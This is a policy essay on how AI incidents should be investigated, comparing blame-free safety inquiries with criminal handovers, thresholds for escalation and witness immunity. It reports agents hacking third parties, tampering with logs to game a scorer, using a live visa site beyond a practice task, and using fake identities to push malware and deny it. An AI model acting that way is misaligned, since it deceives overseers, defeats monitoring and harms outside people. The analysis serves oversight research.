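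Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share data about their models. Another of the aviation regulator's voluntary programmes relies on trade unions as partners, and AI companies have hardly any unions. The railways' experience also suggests that a promise to individual staff achieves little if their employers don't take part.

Some people talk without being promised protection. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to METR with no published protection. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the US government in October that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found and used the real one. Nobody processed the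 applications. Candor is easier when the harm is slight and a model is at fault, so this case is weak evidence of whether an employee who ignored a warning and let a serious incident happen would talk.

Legal duties also get people to report. By one estimate, manufacturers with a duty to report filed 90 per cent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database of problems with the products it regulates. Duties are less effective at getting people to do more than the minimum. When the American road safety regulator left its document rules vague, car makers denied that defects existed and answered its requests in misleading language. One of them later voluntarily recalled cars for the same faults the regulator had identified.

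The first premise is therefore false as worded. A weaker version, that protection gets more people to disclose more, and sooner, has decent support for individuals in medicine and aviation. There is less evidence that protection works on companies, and nobody has measured its effect at an AI company.

### Whether logs can replace witnesses

One objection to the second premise is much stronger for AI than for aviation. An AI agent's log can contain every command it ran and much of its written reasoning. If investigators can read these, they may not need to bargain with witnesses.

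The July hack gives this some support. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, which is a very full account of the break-in from the victim's side. METR's findings about the agents also came largely from transcripts, and they changed most when OpenAI supplied more of them.

The usual argument for starting without blame is that the logs still need explaining. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on model forensics (the study of why a model did something worrying), argues that a bad action alone doesn't prove that a model was working against its developer. The model might have had a harmless reason, and researchers who have looked into such cases have mostly found one.

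Suppose the clinic kept its nightly backup in a folder called "old copies". A detective reading the log would see an agent destroying the only means of recovery. The engineer might see at once that the agent had been told to remove duplicates and had taken the folder's name literally. She could also tell investigators that two other customers used the same folder name. That would be the most urgent fact in the case, and it would not appear in this customer's log.

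Staff also notice things that automatic monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. These were faults in commercial services, so the share may be quite different for agents that break rules during a test. Still, if monitors miss more than a third of ordinary faults, it is risky for an inquiry to rely on logs alone.

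Logs may also be false. METR found that during the July hack, the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an attempt to trick the scorer into accepting their cheating. In a 6 October post in its *Updates*, METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security, because AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Staff who know how a logging system works can tell investigators where an agent could have altered the logs.

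Testimony is more valuable on some questions than on others. Logs can probably replace most of what staff would say about an agent's actions, but they are much less useful for explaining the advice on 27 June that there was no need to stop the test. Emails and chat messages may show who received a warning, but they often don't show how that person understood it. The testimony that logs can't replace is also the most likely to get someone sued or fired.

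If logs are good enough to make witnesses unnecessary, there is less need to promise witnesses protection from blame, but the promise also hinders prosecutors very little, since they can build their case from the logs. The objection that logs can replace witnesses would justify an adversarial start only if investigators needed an engineer's own words to prove wrongdoing, which would mean the logs were not enough on their own.

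How much a company logs also depends partly on how the law treats it. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep less documentation. An AI company decides how much of an agent's reasoning to store and for how long, so a harsh regime without a duty to keep records could leave investigators with less detailed logs and staff who won't talk. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. A duty to do so would help all four arrangements.

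### Whether candour prevents harm

Candid explanations prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. The Danish figures and the two million American reports to NASA measure how much people reported, not how many collisions or other accidents occurred. Wei and Heim find that the aviation scheme has revealed hazards that no other source did, which is good evidence of learning but does not show that accidents fell.

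The best statistical argument for candour comes from near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. In one hospital study, less than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, while 82 per cent caused no harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. Inquiries that wait for a disaster therefore miss most of the available lessons. A near miss also has no injured party, so nobody loses much if the person who reports it goes unpunished. Researchers largely agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

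The clearest measurement of harm itself supports accountability. It comes from a 2023 study by Kesari, reported by Wei and Heim, of American state laws that require companies to notify the state attorney general of data breaches. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because the duty to notify deterred careless practices. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

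The evidence for no-blame reporting mostly concerns how much people report, and the best figure for harm comes from a regime with an enforcer. This doesn't show that accountability works better. Complaints measure harm imperfectly, and a company can reduce data theft with precautions that security engineers already understand. But nobody yet knows which precautions would stop an agent from forming the kind of plan that OpenAI's agents formed in July, so a fine couldn't make a company take them.

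AI inquiries may also find causes that nobody can easily remove. Developers can often patch a security flaw, but Wei and Heim point out that faults in a model's behaviour may be harder to fix in the model itself. An inquiry can still recommend stronger containment or tell others what to look for. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents across several developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Since companies are having similar incidents, a lesson from one should be useful to the others.

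### What accountability loses

Starting an inquiry without blame reduces accountability by an amount that depends on who is protected. Just culture developed around pilots, controllers and mechanics, who have little power and can lose their careers over one admission. Some proposals for AI would protect the developer as well. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests safe harbours that would shield companies from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme.

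A sensible reason to start without blame is that a company that expects its report to appear in a lawsuit will write a short and cautious one. But a promise not to blame the person who gave the advice on 27 June affects one person's job, while a broad safe harbour for OpenAI could cover the decision to restart the hacking tests on 7 July. The company chose the tests, stood to gain from the results and, unlike the on-call engineer, can pay for the damage.

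The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues more narrowly that overly broad reporting duties could discourage developers from voluntarily sharing early signs of trouble. It prefers voluntary channels for minor events. Its members would have to comply with those duties, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. The argument is still reasonable for false alarms and small anomalies, which could easily overwhelm a regulator.

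Secrecy has worked badly in other fields, though. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that used protective orders and confidential settlements to hide product defects from the public. They also worry that, although a close relationship with the airlines helped the American aviation regulator's voluntary schemes succeed, a similar relationship in AI might lead to regulatory capture, with the regulator serving the companies it is meant to supervise.

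On this evidence, an AI inquiry should probably start without blame for the individuals who explain what happened, but the company shouldn't get the same promise. After a serious incident, this favours running separate safety and adversarial inquiries from the first day, because the adversarial one can then begin without anyone having to recognise bad intent early. For near misses, which are far more common, a single safety inquiry with a trigger for turning it adversarial seems better, because few police forces would open an investigation and a second team would waste scarce experts. The case for two inquiries would weaken if they competed so badly for evidence that neither finished, which is a real danger when one company holds nearly all of it.

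### What reporting laws require now

AI companies already have to report some incidents, whatever kind of inquiry follows. The table lists the main duties under the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | What the developer reports | Deadline | Limit on later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Authorities must protect confidential information but can use it for enforcement |
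| AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national market surveillance authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | The same |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The public can't obtain reports through records requests, but the state can use them |
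| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them, to the state | 72 hours | No general bar on using a report against the developer |

None of these laws treats the report as a protected statement. Confidentiality keeps a report from journalists and competitors, but a regulator can still open a case based on it. Wei and Heim advise lawmakers to decide in advance what liability a report creates and whether an opponent in court can obtain the report. Companies and individuals commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting.

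*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, suggests supporting Article 73 with an approach like that of the EU's aviation regulation, which combines a duty to report with just culture and the removal of names. But the aviation rules protect a person, while Article 73 puts the duty on a company. Removing an engineer's name from a report doesn't protect her employer, and it may not protect her much if only three people could have changed the agent's permissions. To protect privacy, the paper also recommends that standardised reports use broad categories instead of narrative text, which would make incidents easier to count but harder to explain.

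The definitions leave gaps as well. SB 53 covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the July hack injured nobody. The clause on deceiving the developer might apply, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Before New York's legislature adopted California's definition, it considered a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, and the hack would have fallen well short of that threshold too.

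Federal guidance from October 2026 fits the hack much better. According to Hoefer, the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses and asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse root causes. But it is voluntary, and Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another developer.

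A bill introduced in the House on 25 June, two weeks before the hack, would add a federal duty to report AI incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026) reported that developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents, including attempts by a model to evade control or resist being shut down. The department could check compliance, and fines could reach $2 million. The department would therefore both receive the company's account and be able to punish the company for breaking the rules. This is the usual arrangement for compulsory reports from companies, according to Wei and Heim, and it is better at holding companies accountable than at encouraging them to be candid.

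Deadlines this short affect any later safety inquiry. A company may have to file its first account within days, before outside investigators have interviewed anyone, and its lawyers will write that account knowing that a regulator can use it. The AI Act allows an incomplete first report, but an engineer who later tells a safety inquiry something different will still be contradicting her employer's official version. A promise that covers only her own statement will do little to make that easier.

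## What a trigger is: the threshold, who decides and what changes

Since November 2000, the statute that governs the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has included the kind of trigger that the AI proposals lack.

### Suspicion and reasonable indication

Under the United States Code's *General authority* (2017), an NTSB investigation of a plane, train, road or pipeline accident normally has priority over any other federal agency's. According to the regulation on FindLaw, this priority gives the NTSB the first right to reach the wreckage and interview witnesses, and it alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence.

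There are two exceptions for suspected crimes. In one, a federal law enforcement agency tells the NTSB it suspects that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The NTSB must then work with that agency to preserve evidence of the act, but the NTSB still leads the investigation and interviews witnesses first.

The NTSB loses the lead in an accident investigation only if the Attorney General, in consultation with the NTSB's chairman, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The NTSB must then give investigative priority to the FBI, but it can continue its own investigation.

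The statute doesn't define "reasonably indicate", but the bar seems fairly low, since the circumstances need only indicate that a crime "may have" caused the accident. The FBI's guidelines at the time used the same words for opening a criminal investigation. Agents needed specific facts, not just a hunch, but much less than the probable cause required for an arrest. In the clinic case, a detective who suspected one of the clinic's rivals could get the logs preserved, and evidence that the rival had paid an employee would probably justify a handover.

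Both exceptions cover only intentional crimes. Even if OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests on 7 July was as reckless as Senator Hawley believes, it would fall under neither exception unless somebody meant the agents to break in. Anyone who copies this statute for AI will have to decide whether recklessness should count.

### EgyptAir 990

The NTSB prepared to hand over a crash investigation a year before these exceptions existed. On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo, dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. The plane came down in international waters, so Egypt, where it was registered, was responsible for the investigation, but Egypt asked the NTSB to lead.

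Two weeks later, searchers recovered the cockpit voice recorder. It had picked up the relief first officer, alone at the controls, repeating an Arabic phrase that means roughly "I rely on God" around the time the autopilot disconnected and the nose dropped. American officials suspected he had crashed the aircraft deliberately, and by 15 November the NTSB was preparing to give the investigation to the FBI.

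Egyptian officials objected that people often use the phrase when starting an ordinary task. The NTSB delayed the handover so that Egyptian experts could listen to the recording. Some news reports had quoted the officer as saying he had made his decision, but investigators later concluded that those words were not on the tape.

The handover never took place. In its final report in March 2002, the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's movements of the controls and said it had not determined the reason for them. Egypt's aviation authority blamed a mechanical fault in the tail.

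The delay probably did little damage, because the only suspect was dead and investigators already had the recorders. If the suspect had been an engineer who still had access to the logs, investigators might have lost their best evidence by waiting. The 2000 law would have moved the decision from the NTSB to the Attorney General, but it gives other governments no say, so Egypt and the United States would still have disagreed. AI incidents can easily cause similar disputes between governments, as the European Commission's questions about the July hack suggest.

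### What investigators must suspect, and how strongly

A threshold combines a kind of conduct with a degree of confidence, and European aviation law requires very little confidence. Under Article 12 of *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), a lead investigator who suspects unlawful interference must immediately inform the authorities and share the relevant information, within the limits that protect witness statements. The safety investigation can continue, in coordination with whoever now controls the site. Nobody has to make a finding like the Attorney General's, presumably because informing the authorities does not by itself take the investigation away from anyone.

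The just-culture exceptions in Regulation 376/2014 are much more precise about conduct, and the clinic's engineer could lose her protection under them even if she meant no harm. But the regulation doesn't say how sure anyone must be that an exception applies. One manager might be 20 per cent sure that the engineer knowingly ignored a warning and another 90 per cent sure, and both could claim to be applying the regulation.

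American rules on research misconduct separate the stages more carefully. They apply to health research funded by the Public Health Service, and they define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, excluding honest error. A university that receives a credible and specific allegation first holds an inquiry, an initial review of the evidence. It moves to a full investigation if there is a reasonable basis for concluding that the allegation fits the definition, and if the early fact-finding indicates that it may have substance. To find misconduct, the investigation must show that it more likely than not occurred, and that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

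Under the current version of these rules, the initial inquiry cannot make any finding about the researcher's state of mind. But the university must secure the laboratory's records no later than the day it notifies the researcher or begins the inquiry, whichever comes first. It therefore secures the evidence at the start and leaves the question of intent until it knows more. That order would suit AI incidents, since early logs usually show what happened more clearly than why. But a misconduct inquiry begins with an allegation against somebody, so these rules offer no evidence about whether people would speak freely in a blame-free stage.

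### Why tax examiners wait for firm indications

Courts have argued over the American tax rule for decades, so its weaknesses are unusually well known. An examiner at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, checks a return with the taxpayer's cooperation, and an ordinary error usually leads to a bill. The IRS's *Recognizing and Developing Fraud* (2023) lists dozens of possible signs of fraud, such as keeping two sets of books or destroying records just after an examination starts. The IRS calls these signs "first indicators" and tells staff that one alone is not enough to establish fraud. To establish it, they need "firm indications", which are acts by which the taxpayer deliberately deceived or hid something.

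An examiner who finds a first indicator of fraud continues the examination. She discusses the indicator with her manager and, if he agrees that it matters, with a specialist fraud adviser. If all three see potential fraud, they draw up a plan to investigate it and review the plan at least every 60 days. The examiner also tries to get the taxpayer's explanation for any discrepancy. She must suspend the examination only when she has firm indications of fraud, and the adviser then recommends a referral to the criminal division if the case meets its criteria.

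In *United States v. Peters* (1998), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained why mere suspicion isn't enough to make an examiner stop. Quoting an earlier decision, it said that otherwise an examiner "would have to cease almost before he started his investigation". Unreported income has many innocent explanations, including bad professional advice and carelessness, and examiners can hardly rule them out without asking.

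The case concerned Florence Peters, a podiatrist whose former husband had given the IRS copies of more than 400 of her company's cheques. By the end of April 1991, an examiner who was new to company audits had concluded that Peters had committed fraud. Her supervisor disagreed, because he found too many errors in her analysis and thought Peters hadn't had a proper chance to explain. Two other examiners redid the work, and the supervisor signed the referral in December. A jury later convicted Peters, and the appeals court upheld the conviction.

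The supervisor's caution looks sensible, but it also gave the IRS eight more months of cooperation from a suspect whose accountant believed the audit was routine. An examiner who is slow to recognise "firm indications" keeps a witness's cooperation for longer. The court found no deliberate deception, but it conceded that the standard is "inherently vague" and depends largely on the good faith of the examiners.

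In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Rutherford* (2009), IRS examiners were looking into a charity that ran a women's homeless shelter in Michigan. They kept interviewing two of its officers after firm indications of fraud had emerged, when the IRS's manual required them to stop. The trial judge excluded the later statements, but the appeals court allowed them because negligently breaking the manual did not by itself violate the officers' constitutional rights. According to an IRS legal memo, a Texas court was stricter in 1978 and suppressed evidence from an examiner who had continued for a considerable time after a firm indication of fraud.

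A trigger may not work if investigators can ignore it without consequences, but a harsh penalty can also backfire. The judges in *Peters* quoted a warning that examiners who fear losing their evidence will send cases to the criminal division too early. The judges in *Rutherford* cited the Supreme Court's worry that agencies would stop writing protective rules if every breach meant losing evidence.

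The table compares the rules that start or move an investigation.

| Rule | Suspected conduct | Confidence needed | Who decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport, preservation | Intentional criminal act | Suspicion | A federal law enforcement agency | The NTSB must help preserve evidence |
| US transport, handover | Intentional criminal act | Circumstances "reasonably indicate" that it may have caused the accident | The Attorney General | The FBI gets priority and the NTSB may continue |
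| EU aviation | Unlawful interference | Suspicion | The lead safety investigator | The authorities get relevant information and the safety investigation may continue |
| US tax | Deliberate deception | Firm indications | The examiner, her manager and a fraud adviser | The civil examination stops and the criminal division may take the case |
| US research misconduct | Fabrication, falsification or plagiarism | The allegation may have substance | The research institution | A formal investigation begins |

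### Weighing the two mistakes

The thresholds differ partly because mistakes do different amounts of harm. Suppose investigators think there is a probability p that somebody deliberately caused an incident. If they hand the case to detectives and the incident wasn't deliberate, the harm is C_wrong. Staff stop talking, the safety lessons arrive late, and an innocent engineer has to hire a lawyer. If they keep the inquiry blame-free and the incident was deliberate, the harm is C_missed. The culprit has time to destroy evidence or do it again.

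The expected cost of a handover is (1 − p) × C_wrong, and the expected cost of holding back is p × C_missed. A handover is worthwhile once holding back costs more, which happens when p rises above

p* = C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a wrong handover is three times as bad as a missed culprit, it rises to 75 per cent. If a missed culprit is nine times as bad as a wrong handover, it falls to 10 per cent.

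Each step in a protocol needs its own threshold, because a mistake does more harm at some steps than at others. Copying the clinic's logs unnecessarily wastes some storage and perhaps an afternoon, but nobody can recover logs that a culprit has wiped. A threshold of 10 per cent or less is reasonable for preservation, while about 50 per cent may be right for a handover. This would explain why American transport law requires only suspicion for preserving evidence. It also fits the tax rule, which requires firm indications before the whole examination stops. There is no sign that legislators or the IRS worked out their thresholds this way.

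Preserving evidence early also makes it safer to wait. Suppose a wrong handover and a missed culprit would do equal harm, and copying the logs cuts the harm from missing the culprit by two thirds. The threshold for a handover then rises from 50 to 75 per cent. In the EgyptAir case, the NTSB was similarly able to wait for the Egyptian experts because the recorders had been recovered.

The formula doesn't account for who is harmed. A wrong handover mostly hurts staff and future users, while a missed culprit mostly hurts the victim. The formula also treats the choice as final, though investigators can usually wait a few days for better evidence. No one has measured the harm from either error in an AI incident, so people who disagree about the threshold will often be disagreeing about how much candour matters.

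### One indicator or two

To apply such thresholds, investigators need to turn evidence into a probability, and intuition is often badly wrong about this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 per cent of serious AI incidents are deliberate. Somebody switched off the agent's logging shortly beforehand in 80 per cent of the deliberate incidents and in 10 per cent of the others, for instance because staff were doing maintenance.

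Out of 1,000 incidents, 50 are deliberate, and logging is switched off in 40 of those. It is also switched off in 95 of the 950 innocent incidents. So when investigators find logging switched off, the chance that the incident was deliberate is 40 in 135, or about 30 per cent. This is lower than the 80 per cent or so that many people would guess, because innocent incidents are so much more common that they make up most of the cases with logging switched off.

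Suppose the investigators also find that somebody used a colleague's account to change the agent's permissions. If this indicator is as informative as the logging indicator and independent of it, both appear together in 32 deliberate incidents and between nine and ten innocent ones. The probability that the incident was deliberate then rises to about 77 per cent.

With thresholds of 10 per cent for preservation and 50 per cent for handover, the results are as follows:

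| What investigators know | Deliberate incidents that fit | Innocent incidents that fit | Chance that it was deliberate | Step triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that an incident occurred | 50 | 950 | 5% | None |
| Logging was off | 40 | 95 | 30% | Preservation |
| Logging was off and somebody borrowed an account (independent) | 32 | 9.5 | 77% | Preservation and handover |
| Logging was off, but nobody borrowed an account | 8 | 85.5 | 9% | None |
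| Logging was off and somebody borrowed an account (often with one innocent cause) | 32 | 57 | 36% | Preservation |

When investigators check for a borrowed account and don't find one, the probability drops to about 9 per cent, slightly below the threshold for preservation. Deleting the copied logs at that point would make little sense, because most of the work of copying them is already done and another indicator may turn up later. A protocol should therefore require investigators to keep preserved evidence until the inquiry closes, even if the suspicion weakens.

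The final row shows what happens when the indicators are correlated. If the company's night staff share one account and routinely turn off logging during repairs, 60 per cent of innocent incidents with missing logs also involve a borrowed account, instead of 10 per cent. The two indicators together then give a probability of only 36 per cent, which isn't enough for a handover. With these numbers, the probability falls below 50 per cent once a borrowed account appears in more than about a third of innocent incidents with missing logs.

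Correlation between indicators is easy to overlook because the evidence arrives in separate pieces. The relief first officer on EgyptAir 990 repeated the same phrase many times, but if it was a habit, the tenth repetition added almost no evidence beyond the first. Similarly, an AI agent's logs can contain hundreds of suspicious commands that all come from one misunderstanding. A rule like "hand over after three indicators" should therefore also require that the indicators not share an obvious innocent cause.

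The results also depend heavily on the share of incidents that are deliberate, which nobody knows for AI. If it is 1 per cent instead of 5, one indicator raises the probability of deliberate action to about 7 per cent and two independent ones raise it to about 39 per cent, so even two would not justify a handover. If it is 20 per cent, a single indicator raises the probability to 67 per cent, which is enough for a handover. It would therefore be better to make preservation automatic after every serious incident, since it takes so little effort, and to consider probabilities only when deciding on a handover.

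### Who decides

Someone has to judge whether the evidence meets the threshold, and the people best able to do so may have been involved in the incident. This happened in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times on seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

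In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to persuade them to accept the code. *Incident Report*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report. After someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and planned to have a second fake account back it up a few minutes later, so that the support would look independent. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

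If a person had done this, the false identities and attempted cover-up would strongly indicate intent. But AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and to what extent it thought it was in a fictional test. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort, so they amount to far fewer than 19 independent indicators.

AISI's own staff had made several of the choices that led to this. They had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters for blocking hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that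 judgement quickly enough as models improved.

This list is impressively candid for an organisation investigating itself, and it would help anyone who wanted to sue AISI. In the same account, AISI calls itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and points out that its own procedures caught the behaviour. Its security team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. An outside investigator might have given more weight to the three days before the discovery.

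AISI would have been the obvious investigator if the same thing had happened at a British AI company, since few others in the government could make sense of the transcripts, but in this case AISI had run the test itself. It notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and other affected parties. It continued to investigate with Anthropic and OpenAI, though those two companies had made the models. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, and the two were still working out the scope when AISI published its account.

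METR is independent of AISI but tests the same kinds of models. At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That result is reassuring, but METR had to check whether it had the same problem. The field is so small that almost anyone qualified to judge an incident like AISI's has run similar tests or works closely with people who have.

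American transport law avoids this problem by having the NTSB's chairman give technical advice and the Attorney General make the decision. The IRS involves more people in the decision. According to its *Criminal Referrals* (2023), the examiner's manager, the fraud adviser and the adviser's manager must all approve a referral, and the criminal division can still decline it. These approvals protect taxpayers from an examiner who jumps to conclusions, as Peters's first examiner seems to have done, but they also take time.

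For AI incidents, a prosecutor with no part in AI testing seems the best person to decide on a handover. People who built, ran or supplied the test should explain the evidence but take no part in the decision. A safety investigator is a poor choice because calling in detectives may end her interviews, which gives her a reason to wait. The police have less to lose from a handover, but they may struggle to distinguish an agent that was told to attack from one that attacked without being told to. When a government body ran the test, as in AISI's case, a minister responsible for that body should not make the decision.

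A rule also has to settle disagreements. At the IRS, the examiner's manager decides if the examiner and the fraud adviser can't agree on whether to look for fraud. The European Union requires safety investigators and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to resolve conflicts. In the EgyptAir case, the NTSB and the Egyptian government had to negotiate while the international press covered the dispute.

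### What changes after the decision

The tax and transport rules have opposite effects on the original inquiry. A tax examiner stops, because otherwise she would be collecting evidence for a prosecution while the taxpayer believed the matter was civil. An air accident investigator continues, because other aircraft of the same type are still flying and might have the same fault.

AI incidents are much closer to aviation in this respect. In the clinic case, the same agent is still working for other customers when the detectives arrive. Even if somebody bribed an employee to widen its permissions, the agent may still be prone to deleting any folder called "old copies". The safety inquiry should therefore continue after a handover, with its own staff and deadline for warning other customers.

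In practice, a safety inquiry's right to continue depends on its access to evidence. American law preserves the NTSB's authority after it loses priority and requires agencies to exchange appropriate information promptly. European law goes further by giving the lead investigator immediate and unlimited access even to evidence that a judicial authority has seized. Priority matters less for logs than for wreckage, because two teams can work on identical copies. It matters more for interviews, because the first interviewer may get a much franker answer than the second.

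Witnesses also need to know when an inquiry has become adversarial. A tax examiner who suspends her work does not tell the taxpayer why. She may refuse to answer questions about a criminal referral, but she may not lie. Peters's accountant and lawyer learned of the referral in January 1992, the month after the supervisor signed it. This secrecy would work badly in an AI inquiry that continues after the handover, because the engineer might give another candid interview without realising detectives were involved. The safety inquiry should tell her before asking her anything else, whatever protection her earlier statements have. If she or a colleague might destroy evidence, investigators can secure it first and then tell everyone.

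The IRS forbids an examiner and her manager to ask criminal investigators for advice about a case she is still examining. An AI protocol needs the same ban. Without it, detectives could avoid the trigger by steering the safety inquiry informally, and a prosecutor could put off the handover indefinitely while passing questions to a friendly safety investigator.

Cases also need a way to return from criminal investigators to the original inquiry. If the tax agency's criminal division declines a referral, it gives written feedback, and the examiner and her colleagues can consider civil penalties instead. The American transport statute has no clause for returning priority to the NTSB once the FBI has ruled out a crime. A similar gap would be serious for AI, since a victim may go to the police before anyone knows that the intrusion came from a test, as Hugging Face did in July.

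The time limits would have to be shorter than those for tax. The criminal division holds a first meeting within 10 working days of receiving a referral and normally decides within 30, or about six weeks. METR published its whole review of the July hack in less time. The half hour in ICAO's training exercise would be enough to alert the police but not to decide who should lead. With the evidence already secured, a prosecutor could probably take a week over an AI incident while the safety inquiry continued without delay.

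## What witnesses can be promised

Suppose the safety investigator in the clinic case interviews the engineer on Monday and notes her saying, "I knew the agent could reach the backup, we all did, and we were running late." On Thursday somebody discovers that one of the clinic's rivals paid a member of her team, so a prosecutor takes over the case and detectives arrive. How they can use the note depends on what the safety investigator promised her.

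### What each promise prevents

Confidentiality limits who the inquiry may tell. It can keep a witness's name out of the final report and her words away from journalists. But detectives can usually get the notes of her interview with a subpoena or warrant, and a prosecutor can then read them to a jury.

A bar on direct use keeps the note out of evidence against her but still allows derivative use. If detectives with a copy read "running late" and search the team's chat messages from that afternoon, the prosecutor can show the jury any damning message they find, even if nobody would have looked for it without her help.

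A bar on derivative use prevents that too. The prosecutor can use the chat messages only if the detectives got them some other way, such as from a copy of the whole team's messages made on the day of the incident. The broadest promise, transactional immunity, rules out charging her over the incident at all, however strong the other evidence.

| Promise | Can a prosecutor quote the note against her? | Can he use messages that detectives found through it? | Can he charge her on other evidence? |
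|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes, once detectives obtain it | Yes | Yes |
| Bar on direct use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bar on direct and derivative use | No | No, unless he proves an independent source | Yes |
| Transactional immunity | No | No | No |

### Talk or lose your job

American courts worked out most of these distinctions in cases about people the government had forced to talk. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967) arose from a state investigation of police officers in two boroughs for fixing traffic tickets. Before questioning each officer, investigators warned him that the state could use his answers to prosecute him, that he could refuse to incriminate himself, and that he could lose his job if he refused. The officers answered, and prosecutors used some of the answers to convict them of conspiracy.

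The Court overturned the convictions. It held that making someone choose between losing their job and incriminating themselves is coercion, so prosecutors cannot use statements that officials obtain by threatening dismissal. An interview can evidently be compulsory even when it feels friendly. Justice Harlan, dissenting, pointed out that the questioning had been civil. Garrity, the police chief, had arranged the room himself, in the local firehouse, and thought he wouldn't need his lawyer at that stage.

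*Garrity* would give most witnesses in an AI safety inquiry little protection. The Supreme Court distinguished the officers in that case from someone "anxious to make a clean breast of the whole affair" who volunteers information. The rule therefore wouldn't protect an engineer who comes forward on the first morning, even though she is the most valuable kind of witness for a safety inquiry.

The rule also restrains only the government, not private employers. If OpenAI told a researcher to answer METR's questions or be fired, the researcher's answers would normally be usable in court. There are exceptions. In 2019 a federal judge in New York found that the government had in effect outsourced an investigation of Deutsche Bank to the bank's own lawyers, and she treated a trader's interviews with them as compelled. Prosecutors who quietly steer a company's safety inquiry could therefore lose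 evidence as well as trust.

### Proving an independent source

The government can also compel testimony openly by offering protection in return. The Fifth Amendment to the US constitution lets people refuse to give evidence that could incriminate them. A 1970 federal statute lets a court override that refusal, but prosecutors then cannot use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against the witness. They can still use it to prosecute the witness for lying or otherwise disobeying the order.

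The witnesses in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) thought this protection was too weak. In 1971 they refused to answer a grand jury's questions in California even after a judge granted it, and he had them jailed for contempt. They argued that only transactional immunity, which federal law had generally offered since 1893, could replace their right to silence.

The Court disagreed by five votes to two. The right to silence stops the government from convicting people with their own forced words, but it has never ruled out convictions based on other evidence. A witness who testifies with a bar on use and derivative use is therefore in roughly the same position as one who stayed silent. A bar on direct use alone would not achieve this, because prosecutors could still use the testimony to search for other evidence. The Court had rejected an earlier statute for that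 reason in 1892.

To enforce the bar, *Kastigar* puts the burden of proof on the prosecutor. Once the witness shows that she testified under immunity about the matter, the prosecutor must prove that his evidence came from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony". The burden falls on him because only the government knows how it found its evidence. If the clinic's engineer had to prove that detectives got the idea of searching the chat messages from her note, she would need information that only the government has.

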